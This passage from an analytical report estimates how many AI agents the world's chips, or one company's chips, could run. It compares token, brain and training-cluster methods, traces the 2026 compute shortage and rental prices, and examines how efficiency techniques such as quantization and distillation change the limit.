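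| GPT-5 on software tasks, high use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The largest result is about 240 times the smallest. The five speed yardsticks assume that a model's token is worth as much as a person's, so even 50,000 tokens spent on a wrong approach count as work. The software yardstick is better because it counts the tokens the model needed to finish a job, but it covers only one model and one kind of job. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed yardstick assigns to a person doing the same work, so even 80 million could be too low for a translation agency.

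Including input tokens in the count causes a further error. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026 and people used 1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. More than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens came from cached text that the models reread. An estimate of the number of workers based on all the agents' tokens would be more than six times as high as one that excluded cached text.

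### Comparing chips with brains

Another method divides an actor's computing power by the amount needed to match one human brain, which gives a count of brains without using tokens. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software.

OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day come to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, enough for some 100,000 brains. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million workers, but it is only 70 times smaller. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million workers, so both that factor and the "tens of millions" in the summary line may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

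The two methods disagree because they assume very different amounts of computation per worker. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs enough operations in a day to generate 144 million to 864 million GPT-5 tokens, whereas the method based on thinking speed counts only 240,000 tokens as a day's work. If the brain figure is right, either GPT-5 uses computation hundreds of times more efficiently than the brain, or each of its tokens represents much less thought than a word in a person's head. The brain figure is too uncertain to tell which explanation is correct.

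The brain method is most useful for a future system whose design nobody knows yet. An existing model's operations per token and tokens per task are easier to estimate than the brain's operations per second.

### Turning the training cluster over to copies

Training a large model takes far more hardware than running one copy, so when training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies at once. Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that created it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For example, if a model takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run, the computing power used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year.

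Davidson estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, which requires hardware that performs 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. With 500 billion parameters, the model needs 10¹² operations per token, so the hardware could generate 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. Davidson then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. The training hardware would then perform a hundred times as many operations per second, while each token would take ten times as many operations, so the number of copies would rise tenfold per generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

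This calculation is generous because it assumes that chips use as much of their computing capacity when generating text as they do in training. Memory bandwidth usually prevents this, and the copies' caches also take up memory.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) estimates that perhaps 100 million human-equivalents could be run, and that soon afterwards they could run at more than ten times human speed. He assumed that a token from the best available model would keep costing about the same, since GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the clusters expected by about 2027 could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on models reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in perhaps 20. Those figures measure only how fast models process text,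 and an agent also spends much of its time waiting for tools or correcting what it has just done.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent model by the end of 2027. Each copy would produce 500 words a second, which the forecast treats as 50 times human thinking speed. This would use 6 per cent of the company's computing power, mostly on chips specialised for inference.

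A million copies would write about 58 trillion tokens a day, three times the output that Denain and colleagues estimated for all of OpenAI in 2025. By the thinking-speed measure, they would equal 240 million workers, even though Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million is a hundred times as many copies. A company could produce the same output with far more copies running more slowly, so the number of copies in a forecast like this one means little without their speed.

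### What happens if better models cost more to run

Davidson assumed that the cost per token rises with each model generation, while Aschenbrenner assumed it stays constant. Over several generations, this choice can affect the estimated number of agents more than all the other assumptions combined.

Suppose that in 2030 a company trains a model that can do any job a person does at a computer. Training takes 2 × 10²⁹ operations, nearly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took by a later estimate (2.1 × 10²⁵). It lasts 100 days, so the company's cluster performs 2.3 × 10²² operations a second. Processing 5.3 tokens a second, an average reading speed, counts as one worker.

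If the operations needed per token rise in proportion to the operations used in training, the cluster can run about 130,000 workers. This estimate starts from GPT-4's reported 1.76 trillion parameters and assumes that the model used all of them for every token; if it used a tenth, the result is 1.3 million. The size of the 2030 training run doesn't affect the result, because any increase in hardware comes with a proportional increase in the operations needed per token. The assumption of proportional growth is probably too pessimistic, because developers have usually used part of the extra training compute to process more data, which doesn't increase the operations the finished model needs per token.

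If each agent keeps needing the same amount of hardware, the number of agents can grow as fast as the hardware does. A rough calculation from ChatGPT's users in 2024 gives an output of 9 million tokens a second, equivalent to 1.7 million agents each producing text as fast as a person reads. With nearly 10,000 times the hardware, the same calculation gives 16 billion agents.

The brain method gives 23 million agents for the same cluster. It assumes that the new model is as efficient as a brain, so it needs no estimate of compute per token.

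Another estimate starts from the number of chips. Suppose the company has 102 million H100s, each of which could generate 256 tokens a second with GPT-4. If the new model has 100 times as many parameters and runs 100 times as slowly, the company can run 50 million workers. Each H100 generates only 256 tokens a second because its limited memory bandwidth holds it to about 15 per cent of its peak speed. If the chips reached half their peak speed, the company could run 165 million workers.

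All four results assume that the model needs no more computation for a task than the yardstick allows. A further adjustment multiplies them by the model's capability per token, which is 1 if a token is worth as much as a person's and 0.001 if the model needs a thousand times as many:

**workers = operations per second × capability per token ÷ (operations per token × human tokens per second)**

The capability term belongs in the numerator, but it is easy to put it in the denominator by mistake, with the compute needed to run the model. A model that wasted 99.9 per cent of its tokens would then count as a thousand times more workers, when it should count as a thousand times fewer.

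| Method | Workers at equal efficiency | Workers if the model needs 1,000 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rises with training | 130,000 | 130 |
| Cost stays flat | 16 billion | 16 million |
| Brain | 23 million | 23,000 |
| Chips | 50 million | 50,000 |

The flat-cost result is about 120,000 times the rising-cost one. A factor of nearly 10,000 comes from the cost assumption, and the remaining factor of 13 comes from the two estimates' different starting points for GPT-4. Falling prices for a fixed level of performance partly support the flat-cost assumption, but a company that runs the most capable model available doesn't get the full benefit, as the gap between Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests.

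### One company's cluster or the world's chips

A developer's training cluster is the right hardware to count if the developer can't get any more. But a company whose agents could do any remote job might soon be able to get more. It could run them on rented chips, outbid the cloud companies' other customers, and spend the revenue on more chips. If two companies had such agents, they would bid against each other, and the chips would run agents whichever company won. If someone leaked the weights, anyone with suitable hardware could run the model. In all these cases, the hardware to count is most of the world's chips.

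A developer that fears theft or loss of control may keep its model on its own machines, and a government almost certainly would. The training cluster would then limit how many agents either could run while the secrecy lasted.

OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 were about 3 per cent of the 15 million that The Decoder reports for the world in January 2026. If all 15 million had run GPT-5 as Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI, the median estimate would have been around 220 million workers. However, the bidding argument depends on agents that can replace people, which no company has yet.

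Even the size of the world's stock of AI chips depends on the measure. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50 per cent of the world's peak computing speed but about 73 per cent of its capacity for running agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. An estimate based on peak computing speed alone therefore underweights the newest chips.

### The estimates side by side

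The published estimates differ in the hardware they count, in what they allow for each agent, and in what they call one:

| Estimate | Hardware | Use per agent | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, most capable models | World's AI chips, from memory shipped 2025–27 | Roughly a fifth of a chip to a whole one (inferred) | Continuous session | 30–170 million |
| Li, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Same | About 1/60 of a chip (inferred) | Continuous session | 1.9 billion |
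| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents, 2025 | 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day | One person's working day | 7 million |
| Brain comparison | Same | 10¹⁵ operations a second | One brain | 100,000 |
| Karnofsky | Cluster that trains the first human-level AI | Share of the training operations | Copy running for a year | Several hundred million |
| Davidson | GPT-4's training cluster | 10 tokens a second | Copy | 300,000 |
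| Aschenbrenner | Future inference chips | 100 tokens a minute | Human-equivalent | Perhaps 100 million |
| Amodei | Training cluster of about 2027 | Not stated | Copy at 10–100 times human speed | Millions |
| AI 2027 | 6 per cent of one company's chips, end of 2027 | 500 words a second | Copy at 50 times human speed | 1 million |

The choice of unit alone can greatly change an estimate. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on a personal website, estimates 6.8 million digital employees for the world, slightly fewer than Denain and colleagues found for OpenAI alone. If that figure is based on roughly the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026, each chip supports less than half an employee, compared with about 15 workers per chip in the OpenAI estimate.

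Accounting for speed closes most of that gap. The same page estimates that its 6.8 million employees would produce as much code and documents as 68 to 680 million people, or about 5 to 45 people per chip. It applies no such multiplier to work in ordinary desktop software, where the best agent of the time succeeded about as often as people did, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. An insurer whose staff work mostly in old claims software should therefore expect far fewer human-equivalents from the same server than a software company would.

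### Whether more agents do proportionally more work

Every estimate that converts a number of agents into an equivalent number of workers assumes that the thousandth agent adds as much as the first, and that each agent does a job to the standard expected of a person. Epoch AI tested the second assumption in November 2026 by giving six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for an employee.

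*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) measured what additional agents contribute. It used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program it can run but can't read, along with the documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests determine the score. In each team, a lead agent divided the task among workers and combined their results. The main comparison used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for every agent and ran each task three times.

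Teams of a lead and four or five workers scored higher than a single agent, especially on the easier tasks, but cost three to seven times as much. A team took about 3.5 times as long as a single agent if the lead waited for its workers, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long if the lead kept working. With minimal instructions, teams whose lead kept working also lost about 6 points, because the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers had. For the price of one team, an actor could have run three to seven agents on separate tasks and produced more programs, though of lower quality.

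The extra agents' roles mattered more than their number. A lead agent that used workers only to explore the program and plan, then wrote and checked the code itself, matched the score of a team that shared every stage among its agents, at half the cost. Additional planners kept improving the result as the team grew. Beyond four workers, additional programmers improved it by almost nothing, because they split the code into more files for the lead to combine, and additional checkers found little new.

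The number of agents in a team does not reliably indicate how well it performs. One team of 17 agents, which included some cheaper models, cost 70 per cent less than a team of five that all used a strong model and scored only 1.4 points lower. Cheap agents were useful only in some jobs. With a strong lead agent, cheap planners achieved 47.5 per cent of the strong team's gain for 13.9 per cent of its extra cost, but cheap programmers lowered the team's score below that of the strong agent working alone.

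These results come from a programming benchmark where the hard part is finding out what a program does. Additional programmers helped most on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries whose file layout the agents receive in advance. That test is small, and the models already score close to its maximum.

Giving a single agent more tokens doesn't reliably produce more work either. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, tested two models on 40 software repairs, with three attempts each. Agents that started work directly succeeded in 59.6 per cent of attempts whether the limit was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, since they seldom reached even the lower limit. In a separate set of runs at 24,000 tokens, agents that first made a plan with the problem in view succeeded in 82.5 per cent of attempts, 29.6 percentage points more than those that started directly. At 12,000 tokens,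 the same planning lowered the success rate by about 10 points, apparently because it left too few tokens for the repair. Thirty-five of the 40 tasks came from one project, Django, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. Still, an estimate that divides total tokens by tokens per worker would have given twice as many workers at the higher limit, whether or not the agents used the extra tokens.

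The more agents an actor runs, the more it matters whether they can work in parallel. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, a thousand agents can finish it at most about ten times as fast as one agent, and a million can do hardly any better. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, limits on parallel work in AI research could delay runaway progress even with millions of virtual researchers. By contrast, a company with 10,000 unrelated invoices to check can give one to each of 10,000 agents. The published totals are the best guide to how much agents could get done when work can be divided like this.

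## What shortages and working fleets show

The published totals are based on the assumptions that chips are available to run agents and that someone will pay to use them. During 2026, customers of the largest AI companies couldn't get as much capacity as they wanted. A few months later, some AI companies were trying to offload rented capacity they didn't need.

### The shortage of spring 2026

*AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times, reports that token use on OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026. Other companies' software uses the API to reach OpenAI's models. An agent that calls a model once a minute, reading 25,000 tokens and writing 1,000, uses 26,000 tokens a minute. If the reported count includes the text the models read, and all of it came from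 such agents, the traffic would amount to about 580,000 agents, up from 230,000. Much of it surely came from other software, so these figures only give an idea of the scale.

OpenAI didn't have enough chips for everything it wanted to do, and it dropped its video app, Sora, partly to free up computing power for programming tools and business customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, and its service failed repeatedly. Its API was available 98.95 per cent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which means about 23 hours of outages. The 99.99 per cent availability that software companies usually promise would allow about 13 minutes over the same period.

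Providers also began to ration usage. In late March, Anthropic tightened its limits on weekday mornings, California time, when demand peaks, and temporarily doubled them for quieter hours. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* lists several similar changes. GitHub set new limits on its programming assistant, Copilot, citing high concurrency as one reason. The programming tool Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas, and OpenAI began charging businesses for Codex by the token instead of by the message. OpenAI also adjusted its cheaper plan to suit many short sessions spread over the week, which makes the plan less suitable for running an agent all afternoon.

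The price of renting an Nvidia Blackwell chip, such as the B200 or B300, rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months, according to Ornn, a company that tracks these prices. The same budget therefore rented a third fewer chips. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, had already raised its prices by more than 20 per cent and begun asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one.

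### Supply and demand in Epoch AI's analysis

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people might want. Its supply estimate covered the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It assumed that all of these chips ran Kimi K2.6, with each user getting at least 35 tokens a second.

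The slower of arithmetic and data movement again sets the limit, but the calculation also accounts for two common techniques. With chunked prefill, a chip processes new requests using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle while it generates replies. Speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead, multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2.

Epoch AI then fitted this model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same design. In the best fit, chips reached 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth. That correction reduced the estimate for one GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

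Scaling this result up to all the chips gives a total that depends heavily on how much text each request contains. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which an agent can reach in a long programming session, they could generate 500 million, one fortieth as many.

Demand is harder to estimate, so Epoch AI used two rough proxies. The first was the number of tokens processed by all providers, which the newsletter Exponential View put at about 5 billion a second. Both that total and Google's own count had been growing about tenfold a year. The second was potential use by the world's software engineers, who number about 30 million. In a 2025 survey, 47 per cent of developers used AI every day. Meta's employees used about 1 million output tokens a day each, and Apple's reported $300 daily allowance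 would buy 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Together, all the daily users would need about 200 million tokens a second at Meta's rate, or 4 billion if they each spent Apple's full allowance on Kimi K2.6.

Epoch AI expects supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year. If demand keeps growing tenfold, it would overtake supply after the following times:

| Input per request | Supply, tokens a second | If demand starts at 200 million a second | If demand starts at 4 billion a second |
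|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 4.5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | Already eight times supply |

Epoch AI concludes that a crunch is probably near, especially for agents. The starting points allow anything from an existing shortage to four years of ample capacity, so the conclusion rests on the gap between the growth rates, both of which are uncertain. The tenfold figure counts tokens from models of every size, and part of the growth almost has to come from small models that need little hardware. Providers can't serve more tokens than their chips can produce, so if traffic grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, either the average token needed less computation than before or chips had been standing idle.

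The supply estimate would also be higher if it included the other 60 per cent of the world's computing power, and lower if it excluded the chips that companies use for training. Epoch AI's newer index, which better reflects what agents need, shows capacity growing 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly double each year instead of tripling.

As a partial check, OpenAI's traffic rose from 6 to 15 billion tokens a minute in five or six months, equivalent to six- to ninefold growth a year. That is a little slower than tenfold but much faster than the growth in supply.

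### Prices after the spring

Rents kept climbing after the spring. By October, an H200 cost 160 per cent more to rent than in January, a B200 120 per cent more and an H100 35 per cent more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which takes the figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Ornn. Even the A100, a six-year-old chip, had become more expensive. Chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, so a rise in the price of old ones suggests that buyers were taking whatever they could get. Amazon raised its price for a reserved H100 from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October, as Westenberg notes in *Is Compute the New Oil?*

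In November, prices began to fall for some customers. An executive at a company that runs models for others said rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays reporting by the technology outlet The Information. Ornn's hourly price for a B200 fell 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy.

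SpaceX, which now owns xAI and rents out its data centres, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic reportedly chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s (Sen, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*). The reduced price is still well over twice the $4.08 index price that caused alarm in April, although one company's prices aren't strictly comparable with an index of many sellers.

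Different measures can move in opposite directions. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an estimated B200 price of $9.52 an hour in late November, up from the week before. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing its own daily prices around the same time, notes that rents vary with the chip, provider, type of service and contract. Large customers mostly sign private long-term contracts, so public hourly prices cover only a small part of the market.

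### Construction delays or a lasting limit

The shortage can be read as a result of pricing and building times. Providers sold subscriptions at a fixed monthly price, and agents used far more tokens per subscriber than chatbots had. Providers would normally have charged more, but they were competing for users and were afraid to, so they set quotas and let customers wait. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September, describes access to closed models as still subject to allowances that the provider can reset. On this view, a quota shows only that the subscription is too cheap for the use it attracts.

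New capacity was also slow to arrive. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said in the spring that data centres take a long time to build and that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. A shortage with those causes should ease as new data centres open. This is consistent with the sellers who appeared in November and the start-ups that began renting out servers they no longer needed.

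TechCrunch offered a slightly different explanation in early December, as World Journal reports in *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. Several price indexes had stayed fairly stable despite the stories of surplus, which suggested that the chips were held by the wrong companies rather than unwanted. But those indexes mostly cover specialised cloud companies, not the giants that account for most of the demand. TechCrunch also cited figures showing that total AI spending had stopped growing, partly because customers weren't using enough extra tokens to make up for lower token prices. If that continues, Epoch AI's guess that demand would grow tenfold the following year was too high.

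Other evidence from the same months points to continued scarcity. In November, start-ups that resell computing capacity were having more trouble finding it, and some had begun to buy their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that supply still trailed demand in the short term, but warned that several chipmakers might be counting on the same orders from the same few customers. Fakti.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI охлади свръхочакванията на производителите на чипове* adds that the memory maker Micron had already sold more than 75 per cent of its deliveries for the 2027 financial year. In the spring, Bank of America analysts who recommended buying CoreWeave's shares had predicted that demand for its services would probably exceed supply until at least 2029. Nearly everyone quoted on either side sells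 chips, rents them or invests in companies that do.

The construction account explains the timing of the shortage better, since a fixed ceiling wouldn't produce a surplus within eight months. Hardware still limited the number of agents, though. In April, even a customer with money to spend could hit a quota. By December, that customer could probably find chips, but at a price that ruled out many uses. Hardware limited most actors through its price, and a change in that price greatly raises or lowers the number of agents they can run.

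### How unequal the limit is

The leading laboratories have far more computing power than anyone else who runs agents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the position at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Company | Computing power | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Mostly rented |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Mostly rented |
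| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres in Memphis |
| Google | About 5 million | Everything Google owns; its AI laboratory DeepMind probably uses less than half |
| Meta | 2.3 million | Everything Meta owns; its AI laboratory uses perhaps half |
| World | About 20 million sold | Probably 12 to 16 million in operation |

OpenAI's figure is the firmest because the company has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Google rents out about half of its AI computing power or uses it to serve business customers, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose what people see on Instagram. Together, the five laboratories probably used less than half of the world's capacity.

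That share is likely to grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the total and these growth rates continue, their share would reach 40 per cent in about two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. It suspects that the two companies' purchases explain much of the rise in computing rents in early 2026. If so, smaller actors could afford fewer agents partly because larger ones were adding more.

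Rental contracts can quickly change how many agents rival companies can run. In the spring, xAI agreed to let Anthropic use its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second site.

The distribution between countries is even more lopsided. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Stewart, leaving about 18 per cent for everyone else. These figures show where the chips are, but a company in Brazil can rent a server in Virginia if the owner and the American government allow it. Location therefore matters most to actors who are barred from renting or don't want to be seen doing it.

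### What a small company can buy

In mid-October, specialised cloud companies rented out H100s for an average of $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, $300 a day rents four chips, half as many as at SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.55.

Long contracts are another obstacle. Customers of the Indian cloud company Neysa who renewed one-year H100 contracts in late 2026 faced price increases of 50 to 70 per cent, and some now sign for at least three years to protect themselves, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*. The same article describes Scogo, a start-up whose agents monitor its customers' computer systems around the clock. Its monthly cloud bill has risen tenfold since September 2025, and its earlier contracts with customers didn't allow for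 the cost.

Suppose a small company can spend $1,250 a day and wants agents that call a model once a minute around the clock. Each call reads 25,000 tokens and writes 1,000, so one agent writes 1.44 million tokens a day. The company has three options.

It can buy tokens for Claude Opus 4.7. By Epoch AI's conversion, a million output tokens cost about $60 with their input included. The conversion assumes the same ratio of input to output and a discount for cached text. At that price, one agent costs $86 a day, and the budget covers 14 agents.

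It can buy tokens for Kimi K2.6 instead, at about $12 per million on the same basis. An agent then costs about $17 a day, so the budget covers 72 agents.

Or it can rent eight H200s for $1,254 a day, almost exactly the budget, at the $6.53 per GPU-hour that Ornn reports for actual transactions. A server with these GPUs has room for 216 agents running DeepSeek-V3 with contexts of 30,000 tokens, or about 100 after allowing for real-world inefficiency. It could instead hold Kimi K2.6, whose weights take up 500 GB at 4 bits.

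Renting a server looks best only if the agents never stop. If they work eight hours a day, a company that buys tokens pays for a third as many, so its budget covers about 217 Kimi agents during those hours. A rented server still runs 100 and sits idle the other 16 hours. A token provider can fill its quiet hours with other customers' work, which a small company can't do. Ornn estimates that running an open-weight model on rented chips costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are fully occupied.

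An individual with $10 a day could run one Kimi agent of this kind continuously for about 14 hours. Small models can run on cheaper machines. In September, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, from 6 cents an hour, or $1.44 a day. Such prices are the lowest on offer, often from sellers who can take the machine back at short notice.

At the other end, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. That is about $137 million a day, or 110,000 times the small company's budget.

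### Counts of real fleets

Anthropic's most-used internal platform was running about 30,000 agents at a time in September 2026, a figure that can be used to estimate the hardware they needed. If each agent ran on a model as demanding as Claude Fable 5, Li's estimate for the world's chips would imply one or two agents per GB300, and the fleet would need roughly 17,000 to 33,000 chips. At 1,400 watts each, the chips would draw 23 to 46 megawatts before cooling, or 2 to 3 per cent of the 1.4 gigawatts that Anthropic is thought to have had nine months earlier.

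Anthropic could therefore have run a much larger internal fleet by taking chips from training and paying customers. The count reflects how the company divides its hardware and how much work its staff have for agents. It covers only one platform and may include many agents that were only waiting for a tool. If all the counted agents worked without a break, they would work as many hours as about 126,000 full-time employees.

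About 1,200 agents took part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. That number reflects the size of the test OpenAI chose to run, and the company's chips could support far more. Running 1,200 agents on a model as demanding as Fable 5 would take between 9 and 19 racks of 72 chips. An outsider with the weights of such a model could rent this hardware for about $7,000 to $13,000 an hour at SpaceX's lower price of $10 per chip per hour. With the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, 21 chips would be enough if they performed as well as in Artificial Analysis' test, and they would cost about $210 an hour. A medium-sized company, or a criminal group with some savings, could afford a fleet of that size as long as a cheaper model is good enough for the job.

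Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026, had far more registered agents than human owners. Registration uses almost no computing power, and one owner can register many agents. The hardware needed depends on how often each agent runs and for how long. If a million registered agents each spent one minute in every four hours reading and posting, about 4,200 would be active at once. A single rack of GB300s could run all 4,200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

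## How efficiency gains change the limit

The calculations so far assume that the hardware, the model and the task stay the same. All three change quickly, so the same data centre or budget can support a very different number of agents a year later.

### Four factors that multiply

The amount of work an actor's agents can complete depends on four quantities:

**tasks per day = chips × capacity per chip ÷ (capacity used per token × tokens per task)**

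Suppose a firm's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day. Over a year, the firm doubles its number of chips, and newer chips raise the average capacity per chip by half. It also switches to an AI model that needs a third of the computation per token. If each task took the same number of tokens as before, the agents could complete 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9 times as many tasks, or 9,000 a day. But the new model reasons at greater length and uses three times as many tokens per task, which cancels the gain from its lower computation per token, so the agents complete 3,000. If it used nine times as many tokens per task, they would complete 1,000 a day, the same as before, even with three times the hardware capacity.

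The number of concurrent agents depends less directly on tokens per task. If a task takes three times as many tokens, an agent takes roughly three times as long to finish it, so the firm can still run as many agents at once, but each completes fewer tasks in a given time. If the extra tokens stay in the context, the caches also grow and fewer agents fit in memory.

*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, shows this kind of cancellation in practice. On questions that models answered with full credit both before 2026 and since July 2026, the median cost of a full-credit answer fell only from $0.052 to $0.039, and it fell because cheaper models had begun to answer correctly. Within each question, the cost of a full-credit answer rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

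The gains from the four factors multiply in full only when each one relieves the resource that is scarce. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the ratio of arithmetic to memory that agents need varies widely with the task, the model's design and how the model is served. A technique that doubles the number of agents one actor can run may therefore do little for another actor.

### What each technique saves

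| Technique | Chip memory | Memory bandwidth | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Saves | Saves | Saves if the chip can compute at the lower precision |
| Distillation | Saves on weights, but the cache may grow | Usually saves | Usually saves |
| Using only part of the weights for each token | Costs more | Saves when few agents share the server | Saves |
| Compressed cache | Saves | Saves | Costs more |
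| Sparse cache reading | Saves nothing | Saves | Saves |
| Drafting tokens with a smaller model | Costs slightly more | Saves | Costs more |

**Quantization** stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The server in the earlier example, with eight H200s running DeepSeek-V3, has room for 65 agents with contexts of 100,000 tokens. Storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 8 frees about 335 GB, which makes room for 112 agents. Also storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 raises the number to 225.

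Those 225 agents would run more slowly, however, at about 20 tokens a second each instead of 34. The arithmetic for their attention steps would take about 48 milliseconds per token, longer than the 29 milliseconds the server takes to read its memory. Because arithmetic would replace memory as the bottleneck, the server's total output would only about double, even though the number of agents would rise 3.5-fold.

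The gain also depends on how much of the memory the weights take up. On eight B300s, the 8-bit weights take up less than a third of the memory, so storing them at 4 bits would make room for only about 20 per cent more agents.

Moonshot AI claims that 4-bit weights roughly doubled the speed of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model it released in November 2025, with no loss of quality. The company had trained the model to work at that precision. Reducing a finished model's precision without such training is more likely to harm quality, especially below 4 bits.

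**Distillation** trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5 per cent for R1. At 8 bits per weight, R1's weights take up 671 GB and the smaller model's take up about 33 GB, so an actor with a single H100 can run the smaller model.

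A large server can hold fewer long-context agents on the smaller, distilled model than on R1, because the distilled model's standard cache takes about 262 KB per token, while R1's compressed cache takes 70 KB. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, eight H200s could hold at most 41 agents on the distilled model, against 65 on R1. The distilled model would need less arithmetic per agent, but an actor short of memory for caches would do better with R1. Distillation helps most when an actor couldn't otherwise run the model at all.

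**Models that activate only part of their weights** need less arithmetic but more memory than ordinary models that perform as well. Alibaba reported in 2025 that its Qwen3 models of this kind performed about as well as ordinary Qwen3 models with five times as many active parameters. By that ratio, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, matches an ordinary model with about 15 billion. It needs a fifth of the arithmetic for its weights but twice the memory to store them.

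Such a model also saves bandwidth when few agents share a server. In Epoch AI's modeling of Kimi K2.6, this saving disappears at around 100 simultaneous users.

**Compressed caches** need less memory and bandwidth but more arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3's design shrinks the cache nearly sixtyfold, and DeepSeek found no loss of quality in its own 2024 comparison. Kimi K2.6 uses the same technique, and Epoch AI calculates that, while writing, it needs three to four times as much arithmetic for attention as a standard design of the same shape. This is partly why the 225 agents in the example reach the arithmetic limit.

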